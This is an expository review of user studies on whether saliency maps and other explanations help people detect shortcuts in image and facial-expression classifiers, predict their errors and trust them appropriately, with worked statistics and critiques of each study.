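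Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Among participants who were not warned about shortcuts, the median rating without any explanation was 4 for both the clean model and the faulty one. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 4 for the clean model and 3 for the faulty one, so the maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty model. Participants who were warned and saw SmoothGrad maps gave the same median ratings. Only those who had both a warning and an explanation based on named concepts rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

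Cardozo and colleagues argue that the maps contain more information than people can see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 clean ones, then trained another classifier to identify which kind of model had produced a single heatmap. This classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on models it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was higher, at 84% to 90%, on pictures from the affected class that did not contain the cue. This is a good reply to the claim that maps are useless for finding unknown shortcuts. But to train such a detector, a developer would need many expression classifiers already known to be clean or faulty.

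People can misread a map even when they know which cue to consider. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Been Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed on each. In one version of the training data the caption always matched the picture, and in others it was often wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it was relying on the picture.

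Fifty people then looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For one network that recognised cabs mainly by the picture, they thought the caption mattered more. The two kinds of map never both led people to the right answer.

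### Why shortcuts inside the face are harder to see

Face crops remove most of the background, so many of the remaining shortcuts are likely to lie on the face, such as make-up, stubble, wrinkles or skin texture. These are harder to spot in a saliency map than a highlighted wall, because a highlighted mouth looks reasonable even if the network responded to the lipstick. The smile that counted as evidence against old age was easier to notice because smiling has no obvious connection with age, whereas almost every part of the face is relevant to some expression.

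Cues that cover a large area are also faint on a map. Suppose skin texture and the lip corners each add 1 point to the score for "sad", with the skin's point spread evenly over 20,000 pixels and the lips' point over 1,000. Each lip pixel is then 20 times as bright as each skin pixel, although both areas contributed equally. A viewer would notice the lips and probably dismiss the skin as noise. The poor results for the blurred background may have a similar cause.

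### Changing the cue

To confirm a suspicion, researchers can change the cue, keep the expression the same and see whether the label changes. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test to verify that their planted shortcuts had worked. They took pictures that did not contain the cue and that the model had not assigned to the affected class, added the cue and calculated

score = pictures that switch to the affected class / all pictures tested

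A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for any cue, and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. Real classifiers may well fall between these limits, because they can rely on both a shortcut and the expression.

Suppose a developer suspects that an expression classifier treats lipstick as a sign of happiness. She takes 1,000 faces without lipstick that the classifier does not label happy, and adds lipstick with an image editor. If 120 of them switch to "happy", the switch rate is 0.12. Editing alone may cause some of these switches, so she also makes an equally strong colour change to the chin. If that switches 20 faces, the lipstick accounts for roughly 100 of the 120. She should also check that the editor has not turned up the corners of the mouth, and record the class scores, because lipstick can raise the score for "happy" without changing the label.

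To test the pain classifier, the researchers would instead need to put the surroundings from pain frames around happy faces. For the errors on older people, they could smooth the wrinkles on older neutral faces and add wrinkles to younger neutral ones. If wrinkles cause the errors, the networks should label the smoothed faces "sad" or "angry" less often and the wrinkled ones more often. If neither happens, the errors probably have another cause, even though the heatmaps highlight the forehead.

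## How people read saliency maps

Anyone looking at a heatmap of a face has already formed an opinion about the face. Someone who sees the woman smiling at the party thinks she is happy and expects the classifier to answer "happy" too. Assuming that another person or a machine will judge things the way we do is called belief projection. The viewer's expectation then affects how they read the map.

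### Expecting the model to agree

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) measured this tendency and tested whether explanations reduce it. They recruited 656 people online and analysed the answers of 631, leaving out those who had rushed. Each person saw 150 photographs, each with two possible categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which one a robot would choose. The robot was an image classifier, and the instructions said it sometimes made mistakes. Participants never learned whether their guesses were right. The researchers had picked the photographs so that the classifier was wrong on 100 of the 150.

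The experiment had 15 conditions, which combined three choices:

- The categories had their real names, or were just "Category A" and "Category B".
- Participants saw no example photographs, four helpful ones, or sets of four that ranged evenly from unhelpful to helpful over the 150 trials.
- They saw no saliency maps, maps drawn in colours, or maps that blurred the unimportant parts of the photograph.

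These choices give 18 combinations, but the researchers dropped the three with unnamed categories and no examples, in which people could only have guessed.

Bayesian teaching, the method in the paper's title, means choosing examples by their expected effect on a learner. Here a computer model stood in for the learner. It calculated how well the photograph fitted the two examples from the category the classifier had chosen (p₁) and the two from the other category (p₂). The helpfulness of the set was

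p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.1, this gives 0.86. The helpful sets all scored above 0.8.

The table compares participants who saw named categories without an explanation to those who saw named categories with helpful examples and maps. The top row describes an imaginary person who recognises every photograph and assumes the classifier does too.

| | Correct predictions when the classifier was right | Correct predictions when it was wrong | All trials |
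|---|---|---|---|
| Pure belief projection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Helpful examples and maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly expected the classifier to be right. When the categories were more familiar, people predicted its correct answers better and its mistakes worse. It is hard to imagine a classifier mislabeling something you recognize easily, such as calling a barn a flagpole.

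Across all conditions, maps improved people's predictions when the classifier was wrong and made them worse when it was right. Compared with the other examples, helpful examples improved predictions when the classifier was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that maps expose mistakes by highlighting parts of the picture that make no sense for the category.

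Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier errs. If it is right on a share a of the pictures, the share of correct predictions without explanations is

0.853a + 0.325(1 − a)

and with them it is

0.789a + 0.440(1 − a)

The share of correct predictions is the same with and without explanations when the classifier's accuracy, a, is about 0.64. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower that share from about 80% to 75%, if people behaved as they did in the experiment.

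Some of the improvement may also come from participants growing more suspicious of the classifier. Without explanations, they expected it to be right on 85% of the trials where it was right and 67% of the trials where it was wrong, a gap of 18 percentage points. With explanations, the figures were 79% and 56%, a gap of 23 points. People were slightly better at telling the two cases apart, but they also expected more mistakes in both. A warning that the classifier was usually wrong might have produced part of this change without any saliency map.

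Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people interpret a saliency map by comparing it with the explanation they would have given themselves. They model this comparison with Shepard's law from cognitive science, according to which the tendency to treat two things alike falls exponentially with the distance between them. In a pre-registered experiment, the theory's numerical predictions matched what participants expected the classifier to do.

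A simple version for the party photograph shows how this could work. Suppose the viewer gives "happy" a probability of 0.9 and "surprise" 0.1, and updates them by

P(label | map) ∝ P(label) × e^(−d)

where d is the distance between the map and the one she would have drawn for that label. If the map highlights the eyes, it might lie at a distance of 2 from her map for "happy" and 0.5 from her map for "surprise". The products are 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.122 and 0.1 × 0.607 = 0.061, so the probability of "happy" falls to 0.67. If the map highlights the mouth, and she would have marked the mouth for either label, the distances are equal and she stays at 0.9. On this account a highlighted mouth can't shake her expectation, even if the network was responding to lipstick.

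### Feeling that one understands

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it with everyday objects. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

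One possible reason people mistake saliency maps for understanding is that "understanding" has several meanings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who knows that a classifier labels smiles "happy", and then sees the mouth highlighted on a saliency map, could make a similar mistake. She knows what the classifier does and which part of the image the map highlights, but not how the classifier gets from the image to the label.

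Ratings may fall partly by chance, because unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* discusses this effect, called regression to the mean, for the related finding that people with little skill overestimate their abilities, and says that its size is debated. But chance alone would not obviously explain why people overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their understanding of film plots.

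In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people using AI explanations. They showed SHAP values in a spreadsheet-like display to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers. Participants didn't need technical knowledge to take part. They used explanations of single predictions to work out how the model behaved in general. After the researchers examined their understanding, participants felt they understood the model less than they had before.

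The display showed numbers, not pictures, so the result applies to heatmaps only by analogy. But heatmaps leave at least as much for the viewer to fill in. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) argues that the illusion leads people to infer things that an explanation doesn't contain, and that researchers have paid too little attention to preventing this. A viewer who reads "raised lip corners" into a red patch is making this kind of inference. A researcher could test for the illusion by asking viewers to rate their understanding of an expression classifier, predict its labels for twenty new faces, and then rate their understanding again.

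### How the drawing affects the judgement

People have to decide what a saliency map highlights before they can draw conclusions from it, and their decision depends on how the software draws the map. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps of everyday photographs. A third of them saw heatmaps, a third contour lines like those on a hiking map, and a third masks that marked everything above a threshold. For each of 60 photographs, participants saw nine versions of one map with different display settings and selected every version they thought faithfully captured an outlined object.

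People accepted maps that covered too much more readily than maps that covered too little, on average 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the edge of the object and 2.4 when it missed much of the object. When maps that spilled over were shown as heatmaps or contours, people accepted about four versions, but only 2.6 when they were shown as masks. Zhao and colleagues think people used the fainter colours to discount the extra area, which a mask doesn't allow.

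The study's maps fitted their objects imperfectly, and its questions were about the fit, not the classifier. Still, it suggests that on faces, a coarse Grad-CAM blob covering the mouth, half the cheeks and the chin may pass as "the mouth", while an accurate map that marks one corner of the lips may look incomplete.

Display settings also affected the answers. For heatmaps, the most influential setting was the value below which everything gets the darkest colour. Two papers could therefore give readers different impressions of the same numbers. It is less clear whether this changes what people expect of a model, since Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between coloured and blurred maps in their prediction task.

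### What 68 user studies found

Müller's 2024 review is the most detailed summary of how saliency maps affect what people can do. It covers 68 studies from 52 publications, all with real image classifiers or similar systems, and leaves out ratings of trust or satisfaction. In 47 of the studies, the researchers compared maps with a baseline that had no explanation:

| Outcome found at least once | Studies | Share of the 47 |
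|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55% |
| No effect | 33 | 70% |
| Cost | 14 | 30% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can have several outcomes. A study would count once in every row if it found that maps helped people spot wrong answers, made them worse at recognising correct ones and didn't change their speed.

The percentages record whether an outcome occurred, not how large or consistent it was, so a big improvement overall counts the same as a small loss in one condition. Studies that measure more things also have more chances to appear in each row. Müller set no minimum quality standard, and only 53% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis. Some of the 33 findings of no effect may be due to too few participants.

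In the review, saliency maps helped most consistently when people had to find out whether a model relied on something it shouldn't, as in the experiments with planted shortcuts. The maps did not help people understand why a model confuses two similar categories.

An experiment by Colin and colleagues, which Müller describes, shows the contrast well because participants always had the same task, predicting the classifier's answer. Maps helped when the classifier was biased and when it correctly distinguished two very similar kinds of leaf, but not when it often confused two similar species of fox. The fox maps may have had the same weakness as heatmaps of bird species, which usually mark the head or upper body whatever the label.

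In another experiment in the review, by Shen and Huang, saliency maps even made people worse at predicting errors that arose because two categories looked alike. Fear and surprise are probably such a pair, because they share many facial movements.

*Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable To A Human?* (Parikh, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2018) found that explanations did not help people predict the answers or failures of a system that answers questions about pictures. Approaches that involved people and treated the system as a black box did help.

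*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* tested whether SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and an "oracle" explanation helped people choose between models and predict how a model would respond to a changed input. None of the three produced a significant improvement. Since even the oracle didn't, making saliency maps more faithful is unlikely to be enough on its own.

When people had to classify pictures rather than judge the model, Müller found no convincing evidence that maps helped, whether the pictures were easy or hard. The exception was teaching, where people who saw maps while learning to distinguish similar categories did better on a later test without maps. The maps showed learners where to look for a difference they could then see for themselves.

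### Liking, agreeing and predicting

Researchers can test whether people like an explanation, whether it makes them agree with the model, or whether it helps them predict the model's output. They often treat these as signs of the same success, but a change to an explanation can improve one result and worsen another.

Agreement with the model is the easiest measure to mistake for understanding. Suppose a classifier labels 100 faces and gets 70 right. Without maps, a viewer accepts 60 of the correct labels and 10 of the wrong ones. She agrees with the classifier 70 times and makes 80 correct decisions, counting the 20 wrong labels she rejects. With maps, she accepts 65 correct labels and 20 wrong ones. Her agreement rises to 85, but her correct decisions fall to 75 because she now rejects only 10 wrong labels. Several of the studies Müller reviewed found more agreement without more accuracy.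 In one, maps made people agree more with the model's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, used faces to test liking and agreement. They asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs, usually with a neural network's estimate shown beside the picture. Some participants also saw an Integrated Gradients map of that network. Others saw a map from a second network, which had learned to use background brightness, or a random map that highlighted areas near the edge of the picture. The estimate always came from the first network, so only the quality of the map varied.

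| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the maps, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Estimate | 8.4 | |
| Estimate and real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Estimate and map from the background network | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Estimate from "Pat", a named cartoon AI | 8.0 | |

Chu and colleagues found that people guessed more accurately when they saw the network's estimate, but adding a saliency map made no significant difference, and neither did the map's quality. People did as well with a name and a cartoon as with the real maps. They measured trust as the distance between a person's guess and the network's estimate, and found no significant differences in trust either. People rated even the random maps above the middle of the scale.

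Many participants noticed the flaws in the bad maps. One wrote that the system did a poor job of recognising the face, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Trusting the estimates was sensible in this experiment, because they came from a good network. It would be dangerous if the network that made the estimates had also produced the bad maps.

The experiment can't rule out small effects. Chu and colleagues planned it to detect differences of one year, and the real and random maps differed by 0.7 years. The rating is also hard to interpret, because participants answered a single question about whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A random patch on a wall can be called easy to understand just because anyone can see where it is.

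Experts may respond differently from online workers. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, tested 31 medical geneticists, who routinely look for signs of genetic syndromes in patients' faces. Each geneticist saw 18 photographs and, for each one, chose one of five syndromes or "unaffected". They then saw each photograph again with a network's probabilities and could change their answer. Thirteen of them also saw a saliency map and a chart of how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed to the network's result. By design, the network was wrong on a third of the photographs.

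| | Probabilities only | Probabilities and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, network right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Change in accuracy, network wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Change in confidence, network right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Change in confidence, network wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Maps did not significantly improve the diagnoses, and they gave almost no protection against the network's mistakes. The geneticists' confidence, on a scale from −2 to +2, rose more when the network was right and fell more when it was wrong. The maps may have made them doubt a bad prediction without giving them enough reason to reject it. But the group was small and its answers varied widely, so Sümer and colleagues leave this for a larger study to confirm.

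Unlike the people guessing ages, the geneticists disliked the maps. They rated the maps' usefulness at −0.44 on average, on the same kind of scale, compared with +0.54 for the probabilities, and more than a third gave the maps the lowest possible score. Their ratings were again a poor guide to whether their diagnoses improved. Ratings of the probabilities were unrelated to improvement, and ratings of the maps were weakly correlated with it (0.15).

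Two of the photographs show how a useful map differs from a confusing one. For a child with Noonan syndrome, the map highlighted the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign that a geneticist can check at once. For a child with Kabuki syndrome, which the network had misclassified as another condition with a probability of 89.5%, the map highlighted the eyebrows. Their shape can be a sign of Kabuki syndrome, but an expert on the research team suspected that many participants didn't know this.

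Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found a similar limit. Feature-based explanations reduced people's overreliance on AI when the decision was easy, but not when it was hard. A viewer can reject the label "angry" on an obvious smile whatever the map highlights. She needs help more with a faint expression that could be fear or surprise, where she has no firm answer of her own to check the map against.

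Neither the age experiment nor the clinical one measured how well participants understood the network, because they never had to predict its answer. They saw it before giving their own final answer. In a prediction test, the geneticists' own diagnoses would have been the baseline, because a geneticist who had learned nothing about the network would predict that it would give the same diagnosis she did.

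## User studies with explained emotion classifiers

Few researchers have tested explained emotion classifiers with the people meant to use them. Of the 29 papers that Johnson and colleagues reviewed, four involved users, and two of those relied on experts. The other two collected ratings and comments but didn't have anyone predict a network's outputs.

### Seven groups predict the same network

For *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) recruited 280 people online, divided them into seven groups of 40 and asked them to make predictions. One group saw no explanations. Three groups saw pictures from a standard method, either LIME, SHAP or a gradient map. The other three saw explanations from the researchers' own method, DEFAULTS, which describes a face by its action units. Of these three, one group got words, such as "inner brow raised, lips parted,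 nose wrinkled", another got pictures that outlined the parts of the face involved, and the third got both.

All seven groups had to predict the same convolutional network. It had learned eight emotion labels from CK+, a collection of laboratory recordings, and was about 91% accurate on CK+ faces kept back for checking. The experiment had two stages:

1. In training, participants saw 14 CK+ faces with the correct emotion and the network's label. Every group except the control group also saw an explanation. For each of six emotions and for neutral, the network had labelled one face correctly and one incorrectly.
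2. In the test, participants saw 28 faces from Aff-Wild2, a collection of spontaneous expressions filmed in varied lighting. The researchers now hid the network's label but still showed the explanation. Participants chose the emotion they saw in the face, then the emotion they thought the network would predict.

The network had mislabelled half of the test faces. The researchers chose this share because the best published accuracy on Aff-Wild2 was about 52%. It also makes the test demanding, because someone who recognises every face and assumes the network does too will predict only 50% of its labels correctly. Someone who guesses among the seven options will get about 14% right.

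| Explanation | Better predictions than with no explanation? | More appropriate trust than with no explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| SHAP | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gradient map | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Action units, pictures only | No significant difference | Yes |
| Action units, words only | Yes | Yes |
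| Action units, words and pictures | Yes | Yes |

Nahulanthran and colleagues ran two preregistered analyses. In the first, the predictions of the control group and the four picture-only groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.07). The second compared the control group with the three versions of DEFAULTS. People who saw the action units in words, with or without pictures, predicted the network better than the control group. Words with pictures also led to better predictions than pictures alone. The groups were about equally good at recognising the emotions themselves, so the advantage did not come from differences in skill at reading faces.

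The researchers write that combining words and pictures significantly improved people's knowledge of the model compared with either one alone. Their results support only the improvement over pictures alone, because they report no significant advantage over words alone. They also did not compare words with LIME, SHAP or gradient maps, since those groups were in different analyses. The words probably worked better than the maps, but the experiment did not test this.

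### What the null result can show

Nahulanthran and colleagues conclude that purely visual explanations are not enough to improve understanding of an expression classifier. Their p-value of 0.07 is weak support for such a general claim, because a real but modest benefit could easily produce it.

The size of the effect is more informative than the p-value. The researchers report an F-value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation among people in the same group. From it one can calculate the share of all the variation in scores that the type of explanation accounts for:

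share = (F × d₁) / (F × d₁ + d₂)

Here d₁ is the number of groups minus one, and d₂ is the number of people minus the number of groups. For the control and picture-only groups, F was 2.21, so the share is (2.21 × 4) / (2.21 × 4 + 195), or about 4%. For the control group and the three versions of DEFAULTS, F was 15.41 and the share is about 23%.

The researchers had planned the first analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that accounts for about 6% of the variation. The observed 4% is below that, so the study was too small to detect such an effect reliably. Its limits are clearer for a comparison of just two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about

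n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people. With 40 people per group, d is about 0.63, which is a fairly large difference. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that any of the maps has a large benefit, but it leaves room for a small one. Comparing all 120 people who saw LIME, SHAP or gradient maps with the 40 in the control group would lower the detectable difference to about 0.5, and the researchers have published the data needed to do this.

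*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested LRP maps on ordinary photographs and found that they improved people's predictions, but only to 60.7% accuracy. A small benefit for emotion classifiers would be consistent with this result.

Nahulanthran and colleagues presented all four kinds of picture in the same masked style, next to the original photograph. This made the comparison fairer, but the result therefore applies less directly to the coloured heatmaps in most papers.

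### Noticing errors without predicting them

The pictures of action units improved appropriate trust even though they did not significantly improve prediction. This is possible because the study scored trust by comparing the emotion a participant chose herself with the emotion she expected the network to give. Trust counted as appropriate if the two matched when the network was right or differed when it was wrong.

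Suppose the correct label for a face is "sad" and the network calls it "neutral". A participant could respond in several ways:

| Her own label | Her prediction of the network | Prediction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Sad | Wrong | Not appropriate |
| Sad | Angry | Wrong | Appropriate |
| Sad | Neutral | Right | Appropriate |
| Neutral | Neutral | Right | Not appropriate |

In the second row, she realises that the network will disagree with her but does not know what it will answer. Nahulanthran and colleagues suggest that the outlines gave people this kind of intuition about whether the network was behaving well. The last row shows a weakness of the measure. She predicts the network's answer correctly, but her trust counts as inappropriate because she misread the face the same way the network did.

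The measure does have one important strength. If participants had simply become more suspicious, they would have gained on the 14 mislabelled faces and lost as much on the other 14. Someone who expects disagreement on a share q of the faces, whether or not the network is right, has an average score of

0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q = 0.5

for any q. A higher score therefore requires some ability to tell the network's errors from its correct answers. This makes the result more convincing than the improvement Yang and colleagues found with maps and examples, some of which could have come from general suspicion.

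Participants did not seem to notice that they had benefited. At the end they filled in questionnaires about their trust in the system and, except in the control group, their satisfaction with the explanations. Neither trust nor satisfaction differed significantly between the groups, so these ratings alone would not have shown the advantage of describing action units in words.

### Where the action units came from

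The words in DEFAULTS describe the face, but don't necessarily describe what caused the emotion label. The emotion classifier assigns the label first. A second network, trained separately, then uses the values from the classifier's last convolutional layer and its eight emotion outputs to predict which of 15 action units are active. The classifier never uses these predictions.

The emotion outputs could also have revealed the answer. Suppose the classifier mistakes a grimace for a smile. The second network was trained on CK+ faces, where happy expressions usually include raised cheeks and lip corners. When it receives a high value for happiness, it may report those movements even if they are barely visible. A participant who reads "cheeks raised, lip corners pulled" can then correctly predict "happy" without knowing what in the grimace caused the error.

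The explanation would then help people without showing how the model reached its answer, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example. The risk is considerable because participants saw an explanation of each test face while predicting its label. A highlighted mouth gives much less information about the label, since the mouth is relevant to several emotions.

One could check whether the explanations reveal the classifier's label by taking the action units from a program without access to the classifier, such as OpenFace. If people then predicted the classifier's labels for misclassified faces just as well, the words would have helped by describing the face. If they did worse, the original words had probably revealed the label. One could also show explanations only during training, so that participants must apply what they learned to new faces.

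Reporting results separately for correct and incorrect labels would also help. The prediction score combines all 28 faces, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the 14 errors. The trust scores suggest that people became better at noticing errors, but noticing an error is easier than naming the wrong label the classifier chose.

A simpler reason why words might work better than pictures is that they can describe movement. "Brow raised" and "brow lowered" refer to the same part of the face but often point to different emotions. Nahulanthran and colleagues acknowledge that their words describe an action while their outlines are static, and they plan to try animated pictures. If those worked as well as words, the difference would be due to movement rather than language.

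### Learning to control a classifier

An earlier experiment by the same group found benefits for understanding, task performance and trust, but it did not test saliency maps. In *I think you need help! Here's why* (Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues, 2024), 20 people played a computer game while a camera recorded their faces. They had limited fuel to move a dot across a grid while trying to avoid obstacles and three randomly moving enemies. If the system mostly detected anger, fear, sadness, disgust or surprise during a two-second window, it offered a hint about the enemies' next moves.

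Ten of the players received explanations before and during the game. Beforehand, they watched a five-minute video about which emotions trigger a hint, how long to hold an expression and which action units matter for each emotion. During the game, they could press a button to see the latest prediction, a description of the active action units in words, and their own face with its landmarks marked. The other ten knew only that the system detected emotions from video and that these emotions triggered the hints.

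These explanations were closer to how the system chose an emotion than those in the later experiment. The system detected action units and then applied written rules to turn them into an emotion, so the units shown on the screen were the inputs to the decision. The explanations did not cover how the system detected the action units in the video.

After the main game, each player had one minute to move a dot using only facial expressions. The distance the dot moved measured how well the player could produce expressions that the system recognised.

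| Average result | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per round | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Hints triggered per round | 0.66 | 2.76 |
| Score in the expression-only game | 26.7 | 53.8 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The players with explanations also reported trusting the system more and accepted more of its hints. Their overall score in the main game was not significantly better, perhaps because the extra moves needed to avoid enemies used up fuel.

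The expression-only game is the best evidence of understanding, because it measures what players could do with the system. But the results for collisions and hints are less certain than their very low p-values suggest. Each player completed nine rounds, and the size of the reported test statistics shows that Nahulanthran and colleagues compared rounds, not players. A player's rounds are not independent, since someone who has learned to trigger hints will do so in every round.

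The video probably accounts for much of the benefit. It showed players which faces to make, while the players without explanations had to find out by trial and error. A written instruction to look angry or surprised for two seconds might have worked as well. The experiment can't separate the video's effect from that of the action units, because the same ten people received both.

In interviews, all ten players with explanations named emotions that triggered hints. Nine of the players without explanations had some ideas that the researchers considered incorrect, such as that a thinking or confused face would trigger hints. Some of these ideas may have worked in practice, because people often lower their brows when they concentrate, and the system could have classified that as anger.

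Players who learn to trigger hints deliberately can control the system with their faces, but the additional hints do not show that it had become any better at recognising when someone needed help. Players with explanations followed the suggested moves more often, but they may have trusted the system too much. Nahulanthran and colleagues leave the question of whether such trust is appropriate to future research. Missed and misidentified expressions affected the game, but the researchers did not ask players to identify or predict these errors.

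### Ratings of two kinds of explanation

Ter Burg and Kaya asked people what they thought of two kinds of explanation. One was a Grad-CAM heatmap of a convolutional network, and the other used words and pictures to show the SHAP values of facial measurements.

Participants rated their agreement with 20 statements on a five-point scale. Ten concerned the explanations of a single model, for example whether they were detailed enough and helped the participant understand how the model works. The other ten compared the two models. Ter Burg and Kaya conclude that the explanations based on measurements increased understanding of their network and that people preferred them to the heatmaps.

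"Understanding" here means that participants felt they understood the network. One statement reads "The outputs of the model are very predictable", but a participant could agree with it without being able to predict an output. Someone who assumes that the network classifies faces as she would could find it highly predictable and still fail to predict any of its mistakes. None of the 20 statements mentions the network's errors.

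Despite this preference, participants were not significantly more inclined to trust one model over the other or to follow its advice. In the bachelor's thesis on which the paper builds, *Explaining DNN Based Facial Expression Classifications* (2021), ter Burg argues that models based on such measurements are better suited to high-stakes decisions. Ratings cannot support that conclusion, because a person can prefer an explanation that doesn't help her notice a wrong decision.

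The two networks also had different inputs, and their explanations differed in both method and format. The study therefore can't show whether people liked the named measurements, the text or something about how the researchers presented them. Adding a sentence to each heatmap would have been a simple way to isolate the effect of the text.

### Describing what the network does

In *Unraveling ML models of emotion with NOVA*, Heimerl, Weitz and colleagues (2022) asked people to describe a network in their own words. NOVA is a program for labelling recordings of emotional behaviour. A network suggests labels, a person corrects some of them, and the network then trains on the corrections. The researchers wanted to know whether explanations help people without machine learning experience do this work.

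In one study, 53 people received 254 pictures of faces, along with labels from a network trained on AffectNet to recognize anger, disgust, happiness, sadness and neutral expressions. Participants had five minutes to find as many wrong labels as they could, and another five to find pictures that the network had classified well. One group saw only the labels. The other groups also saw the network's confidence, a LIME picture, or both. Afterwards, participants explained why they thought the network had been right or wrong.

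The explanations did not significantly affect trust, perceived workload or people's confidence that they could use the software. They also did not affect how sure people were of their own accounts of the network. On a seven-point scale, people's average certainty was 5.09 for correctly labelled pictures and 5.03 for incorrectly labelled ones.

The accounts differed much more. People who saw only the labels gave the reasons they would have used themselves, such as raised corners of the mouth or visible teeth. One wrote that the label "corresponded to my own opinion". This is belief projection. These participants were about as confident as those who had seen evidence about the network. Confidence values didn't change the pattern. People who saw LIME pictures referred to the highlighted areas instead.

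The network correctly labelled one picture of a happy face, but LIME highlighted the background. Only participants who saw LIME pictures pointed this out as a problem. This result fits Müller's conclusion that maps help most when a model relies on something it shouldn't, and it is the clearest benefit of a saliency map in any of these studies of faces.

Heimerl and colleagues conclude that LIME helped people form more accurate mental models of how the network works. Their evidence is mainly a set of quoted comments. The comments show that people had looked at the LIME pictures, but a participant who reports that the network used the mouth may only be repeating what the picture showed. Whether she is correct depends on whether LIME was faithful to the network, which the experiment didn't test. Asking participants to predict the network's labels for new faces would have shown whether they could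 use the information.

Even with LIME, many participants added reasons that were not in the pictures, such as the sharpness or exposure of the photograph. Heimerl and colleagues therefore argue that visualisations are not explanations by themselves and recommend adding text, such as a statement that the raised corners of the mouth were relevant. LIME alone can't justify that statement, so someone would first have to establish that the network responds to the raised corners.

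The pictures included many of the network's errors, but participants could find them without understanding the network. The labels were on the screen, so participants only had to compare each label with the face. The paper doesn't report whether people with explanations found more errors.

Participants also marked the areas they considered important for recognising five expressions. They mostly chose the eyes and mouth, while LIME highlighted larger parts of the face. Heimerl and colleagues suggest that the network processes faces more holistically than people say they do. The difference may also arise because LIME can highlight only whole patches.

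### Recognising an expression at a glance

The newest of these studies measured how quickly people can interpret an explanation. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, propose replacing the heatmap with a line drawing. Their network first estimates the action units in a photograph and then uses them to choose the emotion. Grad-CAM locates the important action units, and a drawing program places 24 strokes around them. The program then adjusts the strokes to minimise

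L = −cos(s, x) − 0.1 cos(s, y) + 0.01κ

Here s, x and y are numerical descriptions of the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label, produced by CLIP, a network that can compare pictures with text. The cosine increases as two descriptions become more similar, and κ measures how sharply the strokes curve. The program therefore searches for smooth lines that resemble both the face and the label.

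In the main experiment, 176 people completed 72 trials each. In each trial, they saw one picture for between 33 and 167 milliseconds, then chose one of six expressions and up to three action units. The picture was either the photograph, a saliency map alone, a photograph with the less important parts masked, a simple outline of the facial features, or one of two kinds of sketch. A preliminary study with 80 people had tested displays of up to 500 milliseconds and found no significant differences beyond 167 milliseconds.

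When images were shown for 33 milliseconds, people chose the network's label more often after seeing a SketchXplain drawing or an outline than after seeing the photograph. With more time, they chose it most often after seeing the photograph. They chose it least often after seeing a saliency map, and longer viewing didn't help. Except at the shortest display times, people identified more of the relevant action units from SketchXplain drawings than from any other picture without photographic detail.

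The poor result for saliency maps is hardly surprising, because a coloured blob on an empty background doesn't contain an expression. Most papers overlay the map on the face. The masked photograph is closer to that format, and people recognised expressions from it much more easily. Zhang and colleagues consider this an unfair advantage because the masked photograph reveals parts of the original, but a person using an emotion classifier would normally have the original too.

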